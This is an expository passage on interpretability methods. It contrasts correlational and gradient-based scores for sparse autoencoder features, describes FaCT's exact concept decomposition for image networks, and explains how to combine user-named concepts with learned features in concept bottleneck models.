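A feature may be statistically related to a model's output even if changing the feature has no effect on that output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that observational scores, such as correlations, generally can't determine the effect of an intervention. Suppose the second entry of a representation h is zero for every natural input. Two models with the output heads g(h) = h₁ and g(h) = h₁ + 5h₂ then make the same predictions on all natural inputs, so no statistic computed from those inputs and their outputs can distinguish the models. But increasing h₂ by 1 doesn't change the first model's output and raises the second's by 5.

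The gradient can estimate the effect of a planned change because it describes how the output responds to small changes in any direction. Guo and colleagues average the inner product of the planned change and the gradient over many prompts. For steering along a fixed direction, this equals TCAV's sensitivity averaged over the prompts and multiplied by the size of the step, whereas TCAV uses only the sign of each sensitivity.

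The gradient and a linear probe were each used to predict how the output would change when a single feature was set to zero, in four combinations of language model and autoencoder. When the output changed, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, and the linear probe in only 17–35%. The probe did worse than guessing, perhaps partly because it used only the last position in the text and predicted no change for features that were active elsewhere.

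In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people commonly speak in Turkey. Removing the feature that a discovery method had ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a lower-ranked feature has the larger effect.

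The right score therefore depends on the question. A correlation can show that a model's output varies with the type of scanner, which may be all an auditor needs. A developer who wants to repair the model by removing a feature needs a gradient or, better, the result of removing that feature.

### Keeping the user's concepts and learning the rest

A model can also predict from both kinds of concept. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) shows how the learned part can work. It inserts sparse autoencoders into an image network and passes only their reconstructions to later layers, so anything the autoencoders fail to reconstruct cannot influence the output. The other layers are designed so that their combined effect on a given image is a weighted sum. Each class score is therefore exactly the sum of the learned concepts' contributions. For one photograph of a school bus, a concept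 for the colour yellow in an early layer contributed 4.3% of the score.

All classes share the same concepts, so a user can compare how much "wheel" contributes to a bus and to a car. Some of the concepts, such as a ship's mast and the white blaze on a dog's face, had no matching label in a dataset where people had labelled the parts of objects. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that users found the concepts easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. But the exact sums apply only to networks built in this way, so they don't explain an ordinary network already in use.

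All of FaCT's concepts are learned. To keep the user's concepts as well, one can write a class score as

a·z + b·u,

where z contains the scores of the user's concepts, u contains learned features, and a and b are their weights. A part-supervised bottleneck trains z on concept labels and leaves u free. A residual bottleneck first predicts from z and then lets u correct the errors. The second path in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' model has this role, although it uses the whole representation instead of separate learned features.

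An explanation can attribute some of a named concept's effect to the learned features. Suppose a model's score is 2Z + R, where Z is "irregular border" and R is independent of it. If the autoencoder finds the feature D = Z + R, the score also equals Z + D. The explanation then gives the border a weight of 1 instead of 2 and assigns the rest of its effect to D, which has no name. Subtracting the part of each learned feature that the user's concepts predict prevents this, because D becomes R and the border's weight returns to 2.

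That subtraction favours the user's concepts, whether or not the model uses them. If the model relies on rulers, and rulers often appear with irregular borders, the subtraction attributes part of the ruler's effect to the border. Separating the two effects requires images that contain one without the other.

Adding learned features makes the prediction more accurate but the explanation harder to read. Suppose a lesion's score for "malignant" is 3.0, of which the named concepts contribute 1.2 and the learned features 1.8. The user can report that the named concepts account for 40% of the score and then examine the images with the largest learned contributions. If most of them show a ruler, the user can collect labels for "ruler", check it like any other concept, and add it to the named concepts. If no one recognises a common pattern, that part of the score remains unexplained. Dividing it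 among hundreds of small, automatically named features would make the explanation longer without making it more reliable.
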